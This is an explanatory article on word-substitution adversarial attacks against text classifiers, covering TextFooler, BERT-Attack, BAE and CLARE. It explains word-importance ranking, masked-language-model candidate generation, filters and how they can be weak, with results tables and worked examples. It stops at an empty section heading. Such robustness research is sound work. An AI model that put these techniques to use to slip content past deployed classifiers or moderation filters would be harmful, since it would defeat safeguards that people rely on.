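# Word substitution attacks on text classifiers using masked language models: BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE

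## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and masked language models

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "sports" or "business" for a news story. Changing a single word can change the class it assigns. One sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence. An automatic search found "spotless" by trying replacements until the classifier's answer changed. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair as the opening example for its software library, which reimplements sixteen published methods for attacking language systems.

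Researchers call such a search a word substitution attack, and use it to measure robustness, meaning how well a classifier's accuracy holds up under changes that should make no difference. BERT-Attack, BAE (short for "BERT-based Adversarial Examples") and CLARE are three such attacks from 2020 and 2021. Earlier attacks mostly looked up replacements in a fixed list of synonyms. These three take them from a masked language model, a neural network that predicts which words could fill a given place in a sentence. Their designers hoped the changed texts would read more fluently and keep the original meaning. A changed sentence can be fluent and still mean the opposite of the original.

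### What counts as an adversarial example

The classifier under attack is called the victim model. An attacker creates an adversarial example by altering an input that the victim model classifies correctly so that the model misclassifies it, even though the correct answer has not changed. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can alter pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. But Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of words are always distinguishable. Anyone who attacks a text classifier therefore has to say which visible differences are acceptable.

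Under their definition, the altered text must achieve the attacker's goal, which may be to make the classifier output any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). It must also satisfy a set of constraints, each of which compares the altered text with the original. They propose four constraints and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

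An altered version of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" should keep the meaning, which rules out changing "summer's" to "winter's". It should add no grammatical errors, which rules out "Shall I compares thee". It should overlap closely with the original at the character level, which rules out garbling the spelling of "compare" and writing "5umm3r's" for "summer's". It should also not look tampered with. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and means much the same, but a reader who knows the period would suspect that someone had altered it.

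How much each constraint matters depends on the use. A sentence that goes unnoticed in a small child's homework might stand out in an academic paper, and people who download a pirated document may know that someone has altered it and not care. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, adopt the same four constraints but replace character-level overlap with word-level overlap. They call any sample that breaks these constraints invalid, even if it fools the victim model.

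Attacks are required to preserve meaning partly so that the correct class stays the same. Preserving the meaning usually preserves the class, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct class. In sentiment analysis, it is more common for the meaning to change while the class stays the same. For example, a review is still positive if its praise for the acting is changed to praise for the music. Researchers can therefore run two different tests with human readers. A test of label preservation checks whether readers still give the changed text its original class. A test of meaning preservation, which is stricter, checks whether they think the text still means the same thing.

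An attack also depends on what the attacker can find out about the victim model. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, assume what they call the soft-label black-box setting, in which the attacker may submit any text and receive the probability of each class, but has no access to the model's parameters, gradients or training data. "Soft-label" refers to the probabilities. They let the attacker see that one replacement lowered the confidence in "positive" from 99% to 70% while another did nothing, and build on the first. An attacker who received only the winning class could not tell how close a failed replacement had come to changing it.

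### The greedy search and TextFooler

A twenty-word review with fifty possible replacements for each word has more than 10³⁴ variants, far too many to submit to the victim model. BERT-Attack and BAE avoid this problem in the same way as an older attack, TextFooler. In the TextAttack library, Morris and colleagues classify all three as greedy search with word importance ranking. The search ranks the words by their influence on the victim model's output. Starting with the most influential word, it proposes replacements, filters out unsuitable ones, submits the rest to the victim model and keeps the best change before moving to the next word. The search is called greedy because it never revises an earlier choice.

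TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, is the baseline against which BERT-Attack and BAE measured themselves, and it shows each step in a concrete form. To rank the words of a text x whose correct class is y, TextFooler deletes each word w in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class falls:

I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w)

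If the deletion changes the victim model's predicted class, the score also includes the increase in the new class's probability. The attack does not replace function words such as "the" and "when", because doing so tends to break the grammar.

Much of an attack's success comes from how it ranks the words to replace. On a set of short film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the replacement words.

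TextFooler takes its candidate synonyms from a fixed table of word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that places a word in a space where similar words should lie close together. Ordinary embeddings can also place opposites close together, because they are learned from the contexts in which words appear in large collections of text, and opposites appear in almost the same contexts. In one widely used set, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive".

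Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected this by adjusting finished embeddings with the help of dictionaries. Their method, counter-fitting, measures the distance between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and moves the vectors so as to minimise the sum of three costs:

- for every known pair of antonyms, the amount by which their distance falls short of 1, the point at which the vectors stand at right angles;
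- for every known pair of synonyms, their distance, with 0 as the ideal;
- for every pair of words that were neighbours at the start, the amount by which they have drifted apart, so that the space as a whole keeps its shape.

Counter-fitting with 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs changed the nearest neighbours of "expensive" to "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". This removed the antonyms, but the new list includes "afford", which is a verb and not a synonym. TextFooler takes up to fifty of a word's nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space, if their cosine similarity to the word exceeds 0.7.

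Two filters then remove unsuitable candidates. The first drops words that are a different part of speech from the original, and the second drops those that lower sentence similarity too far. Sentence similarity is the cosine between two vectors that each represent a whole text. It is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The vectors usually come from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a neural network that turns an English text of any length into 512 numbers. In *Universal Sentence Encoder*, Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared USE similarity scores with human ratings of how alike two sentences are. They found a correlation of 0.782 for the more accurate of the encoder's two versions and 0.719 for the faster one. That is good agreement across a wide range of sentence pairs, but attacks produce pairs that differ by one word, which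 are a harder and narrower case.

TextFooler tests the surviving candidates on the victim model. If any of them change the prediction, it returns the one with the highest sentence similarity. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct class and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the prediction changes.

Greedy search is less thorough than a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines a population of altered texts, but it needs far fewer queries to the victim model. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's greedy search and a genetic algorithm under identical constraints on 1,000 film reviews. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of them with about 3,226 queries per text, while the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% with 77.

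The method's weak point is its synonym table, which holds one vector per word, so "poor" has the same neighbours in a sentence about a restaurant as in one about bankruptcy. Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with a made-up sentence, "The restaurant service was poor". A word-by-word lookup may replace "poor" with "broke", a synonym in the wrong sense, while a method that considered the whole sentence might choose "terrible". Jin and colleagues had noticed the same fault in their own output, where "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) also object that TextFooler's embeddings don't account for context.

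The objection needs some qualification, because the sentence-similarity filter does take account of more than the single word. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise" without the filter and to "melrose spot" with it. But the filter can only reject candidates. If the table offers nothing that suits the sentence, the attack must use the least bad remaining candidate or leave the word unchanged, and the results can be strange. Garg and Ramakrishnan print a TextFooler output in which "This film offers many delights and surprises" has become "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

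### Masked language models

A masked language model (MLM) lets an attack use context one step earlier, when it generates candidate words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the training method under that name and took the idea from the Cloze test of the 1950s, in which a person fills in words missing from a passage. During training, a program picks 15% of the positions in each text at random, and the model has to predict the original word at each of them. The program replaces the word with a special mask symbol at 80% of these positions and with a random word at another 10%, and leaves it unchanged at the rest. Devlin and colleagues mixed the three because the mask symbol never appears in ordinary use, and they did not want a model that worked only where it appeared. As a result, the model also gives predictions at positions where nothing is hidden. An attacker can therefore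 mask a word and collect the model's predictions for the gap (masked prediction), or leave the word in the input and collect the predictions for its position (unmasked prediction).

The prediction takes the form of a probability distribution. For a given position the model computes a score s for every entry in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

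p(v | text) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), with the sum running over all entries u in the vocabulary

Training a masked language model raises the probability it assigns to the original word at a masked position. An attack takes the vocabulary entries with the highest probabilities as candidates, so the list differs from sentence to sentence, unlike the list from a fixed table. The model uses the words on both sides of the position, as *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains, whereas models of the GPT family predict a word only from those before it. In "The service was poor, and the soup arrived cold", a left-to-right model would have to propose a replacement for "poor" without using "and the soup arrived cold". However, the training objective favours any word that is likely in that position, whether or not it is a synonym, and an antonym is often just as likely.

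BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, many of which are fragments of words. BERT splits rarer words into these tokens, so "scrolling" becomes "scroll" and "##ing", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. This lets a small vocabulary cover collections of text with millions of distinct words. It also complicates attacks, because each prediction covers only one token. An attacker has to combine several predictions to get a candidate replacement for a split word, and a single mask can never yield a word that the vocabulary holds only in pieces.

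In these experiments, BERT is often both the basis of the victim model and the source of candidate words. To turn BERT into a classifier, researchers add an output layer that gives one score per class and train the whole network further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The original BERT, which can still predict words, supplies the candidates.

Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, is also computed from word probabilities. For a text of n tokens it is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ)), where p(wᵢ) is the probability that a language model, normally a left-to-right one, assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the average uncertainty per token is equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers take lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text.

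Before these attacks were built, researchers were already using masked language models for other purposes. By 2019 these included lexical substitution, or finding replacements that suit a word in a particular sentence, and data augmentation, or altering sentences to create extra training data. Li and colleagues cite work on substitution from that year by Zhou and others in support of leaving the original word visible. Garg and Ramakrishnan point to a closer precedent, a 2020 study in which Shi and Huang tested paraphrase detectors by using BERT's predictions to change words that two sentences shared. BERT-Attack and BAE used the same kind of prediction to generate candidates in the greedy search, replacing TextFooler's table.

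## How BERT-Attack and BAE find and use replacement words

### BERT-Attack's search

BERT-Attack does away with TextFooler's synonym table and with most of its filters. Like TextFooler, it starts by ranking the words of the text, though it scores them differently. For a text S whose correct class is y, Li and colleagues define the importance of a word w as

I(w) = o_y(S) − o_y(S with w masked)

Here o_y is the victim model's logit for the correct class, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. TextFooler deletes the word, whereas BERT-Attack replaces it with the mask symbol, so the other words keep their positions. Logits can show differences in importance between words whose scores would be almost the same if computed from probabilities. A very confident classifier may give the correct class a probability of 0.999 with or without a certain word, even though the logit falls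 noticeably without it. But an attacker doesn't always receive logits, and OpenAttack, an open-source library of attacks, computes the score from probabilities in its version of BERT-Attack.

The attack sorts the words by this score and considers only the top ε percent. According to correspondence quoted in TextAttack's source code, this limit was 40% for most datasets and served mainly to save queries on texts that were very hard to attack.

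BERT then processes the original text once, with nothing masked. At each position, the attack stores the K vocabulary entries with the highest scores, where K is 48 according to the same correspondence. A text of n tokens gives n × K predictions, and the attack takes all its candidates from these.

The attack then goes through the words in order of importance, starting with the most important. It puts each candidate for that word into the text in turn and submits the result to the victim model. As soon as a candidate changes the prediction, the attack returns that version of the text and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the logit most and moves to the next word. Unlike TextFooler, BERT-Attack doesn't compute similarity during the search, so the candidate that changes the prediction may not be the closest in meaning. Li and colleagues applied a similarity threshold only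 afterwards, to the finished texts.

BERT-Attack removes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") from the candidates before testing them on the victim model. On sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms using synonym dictionaries, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. OpenAttack leaves the antonym filter off by default. When a user switches it on, the program keeps only candidates that a separate synonym source also lists, which brings back much of the dependence on fixed lists that the attack was meant to remove.

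Using the antonym filter only for sentiment tasks makes some sense if the aim is just to preserve the label. A story about share prices is still business news if "falling" is replaced with "rising", but its meaning has changed, and no step in the search prevents this. The restriction is harder to defend in natural language inference, another task on which Li and colleagues tested the attack. In this task, the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing "asleep" with "awake" in either sentence can easily change the correct answer.

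Li and colleagues used MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, to test how much ranking the words by importance contributes to the attack. The victim model classified 85.1% of the original pairs correctly. When BERT-Attack started with the most important words, accuracy fell to 7.9% and the attack changed 8.8% of the words. In random order, it lowered accuracy to 20.2% and changed 12.2% of the words. Starting with the least important words, it lowered accuracy to 27.2% and changed 15.0%. Even the worst order fooled the classifier on most inputs, but it required more changes.

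The effect had looked much larger when Jin and colleagues randomised which words TextFooler changed, but they held the share of changed words fixed, whereas BERT-Attack could make up for a bad order by changing more words. The BERT-Attack comparison also gives sentence similarities of 0.68 for the proper ranking and 0.60 for the other two. These are hard to use because the 0.68 doesn't match the paper's main results, where the attack that reached 7.9% has a similarity of 0.55 and the 0.68 belongs to a separate attack on the premises.

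### Why BERT-Attack leaves the word visible

If an attacker masks "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT has little basis for choosing "cat" over "dog", because both make equally fluent sentences. If the attacker leaves "cat" in the input, BERT's prediction at that position depends on both the word and its context. Li and colleagues argue that leaving the word unmasked produces substitutes closer in meaning to the original.

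BERT-Attack also argues that leaving words unmasked saves computation. Masked prediction needs a new run of BERT for every word the attack tries to replace, while unmasked prediction needs one run for the whole text. This does save runs, but the saving looks modest compared with the number of queries to the victim model. On the paper's long film reviews, which average 215 words, the attack changed 4.4% of the words, or about nine per review, and sent the victim model 454 queries. Masking would have added perhaps ten or twenty BERT runs to those several hundred queries.

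One drawback of the single run is that it generates all the candidates from the original text, so they don't reflect earlier replacements. If the attack has already replaced "cat" with "horse", its candidates for "purring" still come from the sentence about a cat.

Li and colleagues cite work on lexical substitution for the claim about meaning. But Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, had found problems with both masking the word and leaving it visible. When they masked it, BERT was very likely to propose words that fitted the sentence but meant something else. When they left it visible, BERT gave about 99.99% of the probability to the original word, and they considered it unreliable to choose alternatives from the remaining 0.01%.

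In one example, a sentence describes a birthday wine as "too strong to drink". BERT's top suggestions were "hot", "thick", "sweet" and "much" when "strong" was masked, and "stronger", "strongly", "hard" and "much" when it was visible. The masked suggestions lose the original meaning, since a wine that is too sweet need not be strong. The visible ones stay closer to the original word, but "too stronger to drink" is ungrammatical. At least in this sentence, showing BERT the word keeps its suggestions closer in meaning but makes them less grammatical. BERT-Attack leaves the word visible and does not filter by part of speech, so it would test "stronger" on the victim model.

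Zhou and colleagues settled on a compromise. They set 30% of the numbers in the word's input vector to zero, a technique called dropout, so that BERT received only a blurred version of the word. For the wine it then proposed "tough", "powerful", "potent" and "hard". They gave each candidate v for the original word w a proposal score:

s_p(v) = log [ P(v | blurred text) / (1 − P(w | blurred text)) ]

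The denominator removes the original word's share of the probability, which leaves v in competition only with other possible replacements.

A second score, s_v, estimates how little the substitution changes the sentence. BERT gives each token a vector that reflects its context. Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between each token's vectors before and after the substitution, then summed the cosines, giving more weight to tokens more closely connected to the replaced word. They ranked candidates by s_v + 0.01 s_p. In the wine sentence, s_v was 0.93 for "powerful", 0.92 for "tough" and 0.86 for "hot".

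The table gives the percentage of cases in a standard test, the SemEval 2007 dataset, in which the first suggestion was an accepted substitute.

| Input to BERT | Ranked by BERT's predictions alone | Ranked with the change to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Word masked | 5.7 | 43.3 |
| Word visible | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Word partly masked | 13.1 | 51.1 |

These results partly support Li and colleagues' choice to leave the word visible in BERT-Attack. Doing so beat masking the word on nine of the ten scores that Zhou and colleagues reported for BERT's unaided predictions on two datasets. But the difference is small compared with the gain from the second ranking step, which BERT-Attack omits. That step multiplied every figure in the first column by about four or more.

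The low figures for BERT alone may also depend on details of the set-up. *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (2022), a later study of lexical substitution, reports experiments that contradict the poor performance Zhou and colleagues found.

### Words that BERT splits into pieces

BERT splits a rare word into pieces, and each piece occupies its own position in the input. The grid of predictions therefore has K entries for each piece but none for the whole word. BERT-Attack builds whole-word candidates by joining one prediction for each piece, in every possible combination, which gives K^t candidates for a word of t pieces. It then uses BERT to compute the perplexity of each candidate and keeps the K with the lowest perplexity.

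With K = 48, a word of two pieces has 2,304 combinations, a word of three has 110,592 and a word of four has more than 5.3 million. Many of these combinations are not English words, because BERT predicts each piece independently of the predictions selected for its neighbours. The perplexity ranking is the main safeguard against invented words.

Both libraries differ from the description here. OpenAttack takes only four predictions per piece, which gives 64 combinations for a three-piece word, and scores only the first 24. Those 24 all begin with one of BERT's top two predictions for the first piece. OpenAttack also feeds each combination to BERT without the rest of the sentence, so the ranking can favor plausible spellings but can't reflect how well a word fits the context.

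TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, the module that generates candidates for both attacks, goes through all the combinations and computes their perplexities from the single run over the sentence. However, it sorts the combinations without storing the sorted list, so it takes the first K in the order it generated them. That order changes the last piece first. Since the original word is visible, BERT's top prediction for each earlier piece is usually the piece already there, so most of the candidates for "scrolling" would begin with "scroll".

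Trying every combination is slow. TextAttack's developers warned users about the speed and, according to its current documentation, have lowered the default K from 48 to 8, which cuts the number of combinations for a three-piece word to 512.

To measure how much split words contribute, Li and colleagues reran the attack, skipping those words. The MNLI rows show attacks on the premise.

| Dataset | Split words | Accuracy under attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Sentence similarity |
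|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Attacked | 5.1 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| Yelp reviews | Skipped | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.74 |
| MNLI | Attacked | 11.9 | 7.9 | 0.68 |
| MNLI | Skipped | 14.7 | 9.3 | 0.63 |

Attacking words that the tokenizer splits into pieces improves the results a little on every measure. This is probably because some of the most important words in a text are rare, and an attack that skips them must change several less important words instead. The similarity scores do not show whether the replacements are real words.

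In Li and colleagues' runs on film reviews, the attack took 16.0 seconds per text with split words and 14.2 without them. That difference seems too small if the program scored 110,592 combinations for each word of three pieces, so it probably used a cap like OpenAttack's.

### BAE's search

BAE is closer to TextFooler than BERT-Attack is. Garg and Ramakrishnan keep TextFooler's ranking of words by deletion and its part-of-speech and sentence similarity filters. The main change is that a masked language model supplies the candidate replacements.

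For each word in the ranking, BAE masks the word and runs BERT on the text with any earlier replacements in place. Unlike BERT-Attack, it therefore takes those replacements into account when it generates new candidates. It uses BERT's top 50 predictions for the masked position. Because one mask covers a whole word, BAE never has to combine predictions, but it can propose only words that are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. In correspondence quoted in TextAttack, one of the researchers explained that they discarded any prediction that was only a word fragment.

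Garg and Ramakrishnan knew that masking a word loses its meaning. In their example, "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad" if "good" is masked. BAE relies on filters to catch such replacements. The threshold for sentence similarity is 0.8. The paper's appendix adds a stop-word filter and, for sentiment tasks, an antonym filter based on counter-fitted embeddings. TextAttack's version of BAE has no antonym filter.

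BAE's similarity filter is weaker than one would expect from its threshold of 0.8. Garg and Ramakrishnan kept most of TextFooler's settings to make the comparison with it fair. According to the same correspondence, BAE therefore compared only the 15 words around the change, and for shorter texts it lowered the threshold to 0.1, which accepts nearly everything. In four of BAE's seven test datasets, the average text has fewer than 12 words. BAE also compared each new version with the text just before the latest change, not the original, so a series of small changes could add up to a large one.

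BAE tries all the surviving candidates at a position and chooses among them by TextFooler's rule. If several change the victim model's prediction, BAE returns the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, whereas BERT-Attack stops at the first one that changes the prediction.

The paper's examples show that masked prediction tends to produce natural sentences, though the meaning can shift. In a restaurant review, BAE changed "great", describing the server, to "decent", and "perfect", describing the service, to "outstanding". "Decent" is fainter praise than "great". In a film review, it replaced "many delights" with "enough delights", which is also weaker. TextFooler's version of the restaurant review is less natural, with "we assumed faultless services" in place of "we had perfect service".

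### One sentence through both attacks

Suppose a sentiment classifier rates "The waiter was friendly" as positive with a probability of 0.96. The numbers and candidate lists in this example are invented.

BERT-Attack masks each word in turn and scores it by how far the logit for "positive" falls. The logit falls from 3.1 to 0.6 without "friendly" and to 2.9 without "waiter", so their scores are 2.5 and 0.2. BAE deletes each word instead and uses the fall in probability. The probability of "positive" falls from 0.96 to 0.58 without "friendly" and to 0.94 without "waiter", so their scores are 0.38 and 0.02. Both attacks start with "friendly", but they get replacement candidates from BERT in different ways.

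| Rank | Word visible (BERT-Attack) | Word masked (BAE) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | friendly (0.9990) | waiting (0.14) |
| 2 | polite (0.0004) | friendly (0.06) |
| 3 | pleasant (0.0002) | rude (0.05) |
| 4 | hostile (0.0001) | young (0.04) |
| 5 | warm (0.00005) | polite (0.03) |

When the word is visible, BERT gives almost all the probability to "friendly", and nearly all the alternatives are related to it, including an antonym. With the word masked, BERT receives only "The waiter was" and a gap, so it predicts things a waiter might be or do, including "friendly".

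BERT-Attack discards the original word, and its antonym filter removes "hostile". It first tries "polite", which lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.83. It then tries "pleasant", which lowers the probability to 0.44 and changes the prediction. The attack stops there, without trying "warm", and returns "The waiter was pleasant".

BAE also discards the original word. Its part-of-speech filter removes "waiting", which is a verb. Suppose the antonym filter removes "hostile" as an antonym of "friendly" but misses "rude". The sentence has only four words, so the similarity filter lets almost anything through, and "rude", "young" and "polite" all go to the victim model. "Polite" leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.83, "young" lowers it to 0.41 and "rude" to 0.03. "Young" and "rude" both change the prediction, so BAE picks the one with the higher sentence similarity. If "rude" scores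 0.84 and "young" 0.71, which is plausible because "rude" and "friendly" both describe manners, BAE returns "The waiter was rude".

The victim model now correctly rates the sentence as negative. Because the correct class has changed, the sentence is not an adversarial example, but a program that checks only whether the prediction changed would count it as a success. BERT-Attack can make the same mistake. It would have removed "hostile" only in a sentiment analysis task, and even then its filter might have missed the word if its dictionary was incomplete.

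A longer sentence would probably have helped BAE. If the review had gone on to say that the waiter remembered everyone's name, "rude" would have been a less likely prediction. Li and colleagues likewise consider BERT-Attack's contextual replacement less reasonable in very short texts, so in natural language inference they also attacked the premises, whereas earlier attacks had concentrated on the shorter hypotheses. For such short texts, they suggest combining BERT-Attack with ordinary synonym replacement.

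Later research sometimes confuses which attack uses masked prediction and which uses unmasked. Chiang and Lee, who compare the two kinds of prediction directly, attribute masked prediction to BERT-Attack and unmasked prediction to BAE. The original papers describe the opposite, and the code in TextAttack and OpenAttack agrees with them. The mistake doesn't affect Chiang and Lee's measurements of the candidates, since they generated the candidates with BERT themselves. But their results for masked prediction are relevant to BAE, and those for unmasked prediction to BERT-Attack.

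### Inserting words as well as replacing them

A mask does not have to stand where a word stood. If an attacker puts one between two words, BERT predicts a word to insert there. BAE uses this to add text as well as change it, and Garg and Ramakrishnan define four modes by what the attack may do at each word t in the ranking:

- BAE-R replaces t.
- BAE-I inserts a new word to the left or right of t.
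- BAE-R/I either replaces t or inserts a word beside it.
- BAE-R+I first replaces t and then inserts a word beside the replacement.

Inserted words go through the similarity, stop-word and antonym filters, but not the part-of-speech filter, because there is no original word to match. Garg and Ramakrishnan do not explain how BAE-R/I chooses between its two options at a given word. OpenAttack's implementation chooses at random.

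Insertion keeps every original word in its original order, but it can still change the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, BAE-I turns "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". "Lovely" and "pleasant" only add to the praise, but "platform" changes the subject from a film to something more like a streaming service.

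Garg and Ramakrishnan also checked whether BAE-R or BAE-I alone could succeed on the inputs where BAE-R/I did. They used three datasets: MR (short film reviews), Subj (sentences to be classified as subjective or objective) and TREC (questions to be classified by type). The victim models were BERT and two older kinds of neural network, a word-LSTM and a word-CNN. Each figure below is the percentage of test inputs on which BAE-R/I succeeded but the mode or modes named at the top of the column failed.

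| Dataset | Victim model | BAE-R failed | BAE-I failed | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | word-LSTM | 15.1 | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| MR | word-CNN | 12.4 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| MR | BERT | 24.3 | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| Subj | word-LSTM | 14.4 | 12.3 | 5.1 |
| Subj | word-CNN | 16.2 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| Subj | BERT | 13.9 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| TREC | word-LSTM | 16.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| TREC | word-CNN | 20.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| TREC | BERT | 14.0 | 8.6 | 2.4 |

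The inputs counted in the last column are also counted in each of the two columns before it, so subtracting it from each separates the cases. For BERT on film reviews, insertion but not replacement succeeded on 18.6% of the inputs, replacement but not insertion on 7.2%, and only an attack that could combine the two on 5.7%. Insertion was more useful than replacement in all nine rows, by a wide margin on TREC and a narrow one on Subj.

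Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that the freedom to insert words matters, but part of the advantage may come from making more attempts. Replacement has one position to fill at each word, insertion on either side has two, and BAE-R/I has all three. The comparison does not hold the number of candidates or queries equal, so it can't separate the effect of extra attempts from the value of insertion itself. It also counts only changed predictions, so an inserted word that reverses the meaning of a review counts the same as one that preserves it.

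## How CLARE replaces, inserts and merges words

### Three places to put the mask

BERT-Attack can only replace one word with another, and BAE can replace or insert words. CLARE can do both and can also merge two words into one. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, which is short for "ContextuaLized AdversaRial Example". The paper's first author, Dianqi Li, is not the Linyang Li who led the work on BERT-Attack.

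For every edit, CLARE first puts a single mask into the text, and a masked language model then proposes tokens to fill it. The three actions differ in where the mask goes. In the table, the text has n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and □ stands for the mask.

| Action at position i | Text with the mask | Length once filled |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ □ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ | n |
| Insert | x₁ … xᵢ □ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ | n + 1 |
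| Merge | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ □ xᵢ₊₂ … xₙ | n − 1 |

Replace masks one token, as BAE does, and might change "The movie is fantastic" to "The movie is amazing". Insert adds a mask between two tokens, so "I recommend" can become "I highly recommend". Merge puts one mask over two neighbouring tokens, so "New York" can become "Seattle". If the new token is one of the original two, Merge deletes the other, as when "New York" becomes "York". Li, Zhang and colleagues count such a deletion as one modified word and a merge into a new word as two.

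Changing the length of a text allows rewordings that one-for-one substitution cannot produce. One news story described talks between Sprint and Qualcomm about "a network the chipmaker is building to deliver live television". CLARE changed this to "a network Qualcomm is building to deliver cable television". Merging "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm" keeps the meaning because Qualcomm is the chipmaker in this story, but a synonym table would not contain this replacement. The other edit, from "live" to "cable", changes what the network is for. TextFooler's version of the same passage has "the chipmaker is consolidation to doing viva television".

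CLARE merges only noun phrases, which it finds with NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that this restriction made the output more grammatical. This is probably because a single noun can often replace a noun phrase, as "chief" can replace "cybersecurity chief", while hardly any single word can replace "resigned yesterday" or "after a".

CLARE fills each mask with one token, so no single action can replace a word with a phrase. *ValCAT* (2022), a later attack, widened the unit of change from single words to runs of consecutive words.

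### Choosing a token for each mask

Write x̃ for the text with the mask and x̃(z) for the same text with the token z in the mask's place. The candidates for that mask are the set

Z = { z in V : p(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃(z)) > ℓ }

V is the vocabulary of the masked language model, and p is the probability the model gives to a token. CLARE uses a distilled version of RoBERTa, which is a smaller model trained to imitate the full one. RoBERTa is itself a retrained variant of BERT. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the distilled version for speed. The function sim measures sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder over a window of 15 words around the change. In CLARE, k is 0.005 and ℓ is 0.7. Higher values give texts that are more fluent and closer to the original, but fewer attacks succeed.

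BAE takes the model's top 50 predictions at every position, even where the model gives one word nearly all the probability. CLARE's threshold lets the number of candidates vary with the context. Because the probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 200 of the 50,265 tokens in the vocabulary can have a probability above 0.005, and on average 42 passed both tests. A very predictable position may have only a few candidates or none, and CLARE drops any action whose candidate set is empty.

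CLARE has no part-of-speech filter and no list of antonyms, so it can use any word that fits the sentence and meets the similarity threshold. In one restaurant review, the writer says the server was new, "but that did not impact our service at all". CLARE changed "impact" to "enhance", which makes the reassurance read more like a complaint.

From the candidate set, CLARE picks the token that most lowers the victim model's probability for the correct class y:

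z* = the z in Z with the smallest P(y | x̃(z))

The score of an action a is that same probability with a minus sign, so that the most damaging action has the highest score:

s(a) = −P(y | a(x)), where a(x) is the text after the action

From the tokens that pass the similarity threshold, CLARE chooses the one that lowers the victim model's confidence most. Unlike BAE, it does this even if a token closer to the original would also have changed the prediction.

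### From single edits to a changed text

CLARE turns these separate actions into an attack in four steps:

1. At every position, it builds the best Replace, Insert and Merge from the original text. This gives at most 3n actions.
2. It keeps only the highest-scoring action at each position, which leaves at most n.
3. It applies the highest-scoring action on the list, removes it from the list and submits the changed text to the victim model.
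4. If the prediction has changed, it returns the text. Otherwise it goes back to step 3, and it gives up after T actions.

*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack through Probability Difference Guided Beam Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which replaces CLARE's search with a different one, reports that T was 20 in CLARE's experiments. Insert and Merge shift the tokens that follow them, so CLARE renumbers the remaining actions after each such edit.

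The limit of one action per position stops repeated edits in one place. Without it, CLARE might merge "New York" into "Seattle" and then replace "Seattle" with "Boston". Li, Zhang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the limit improved fluency and grammar.

For tasks with two sentences, such as natural language inference, CLARE attacks only the longer sentence and doesn't change any token that also appears in the shorter one. A premise usually has to share names and numbers with a hypothesis to imply it, so changing a shared name would often change the correct answer.

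Testing every candidate takes many queries to the victim model. For an AG News story of average length (46 words), Replace and Insert alone would require roughly 2 × 46 × 42, or nearly 3,900, queries before CLARE makes its first edit, as estimated from the averages. Li, Ma and colleagues report that BERT-Attack needed 213 queries per text on the same dataset. CLARE also has to run the masked language model once for each mask.

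### The cybersecurity chief

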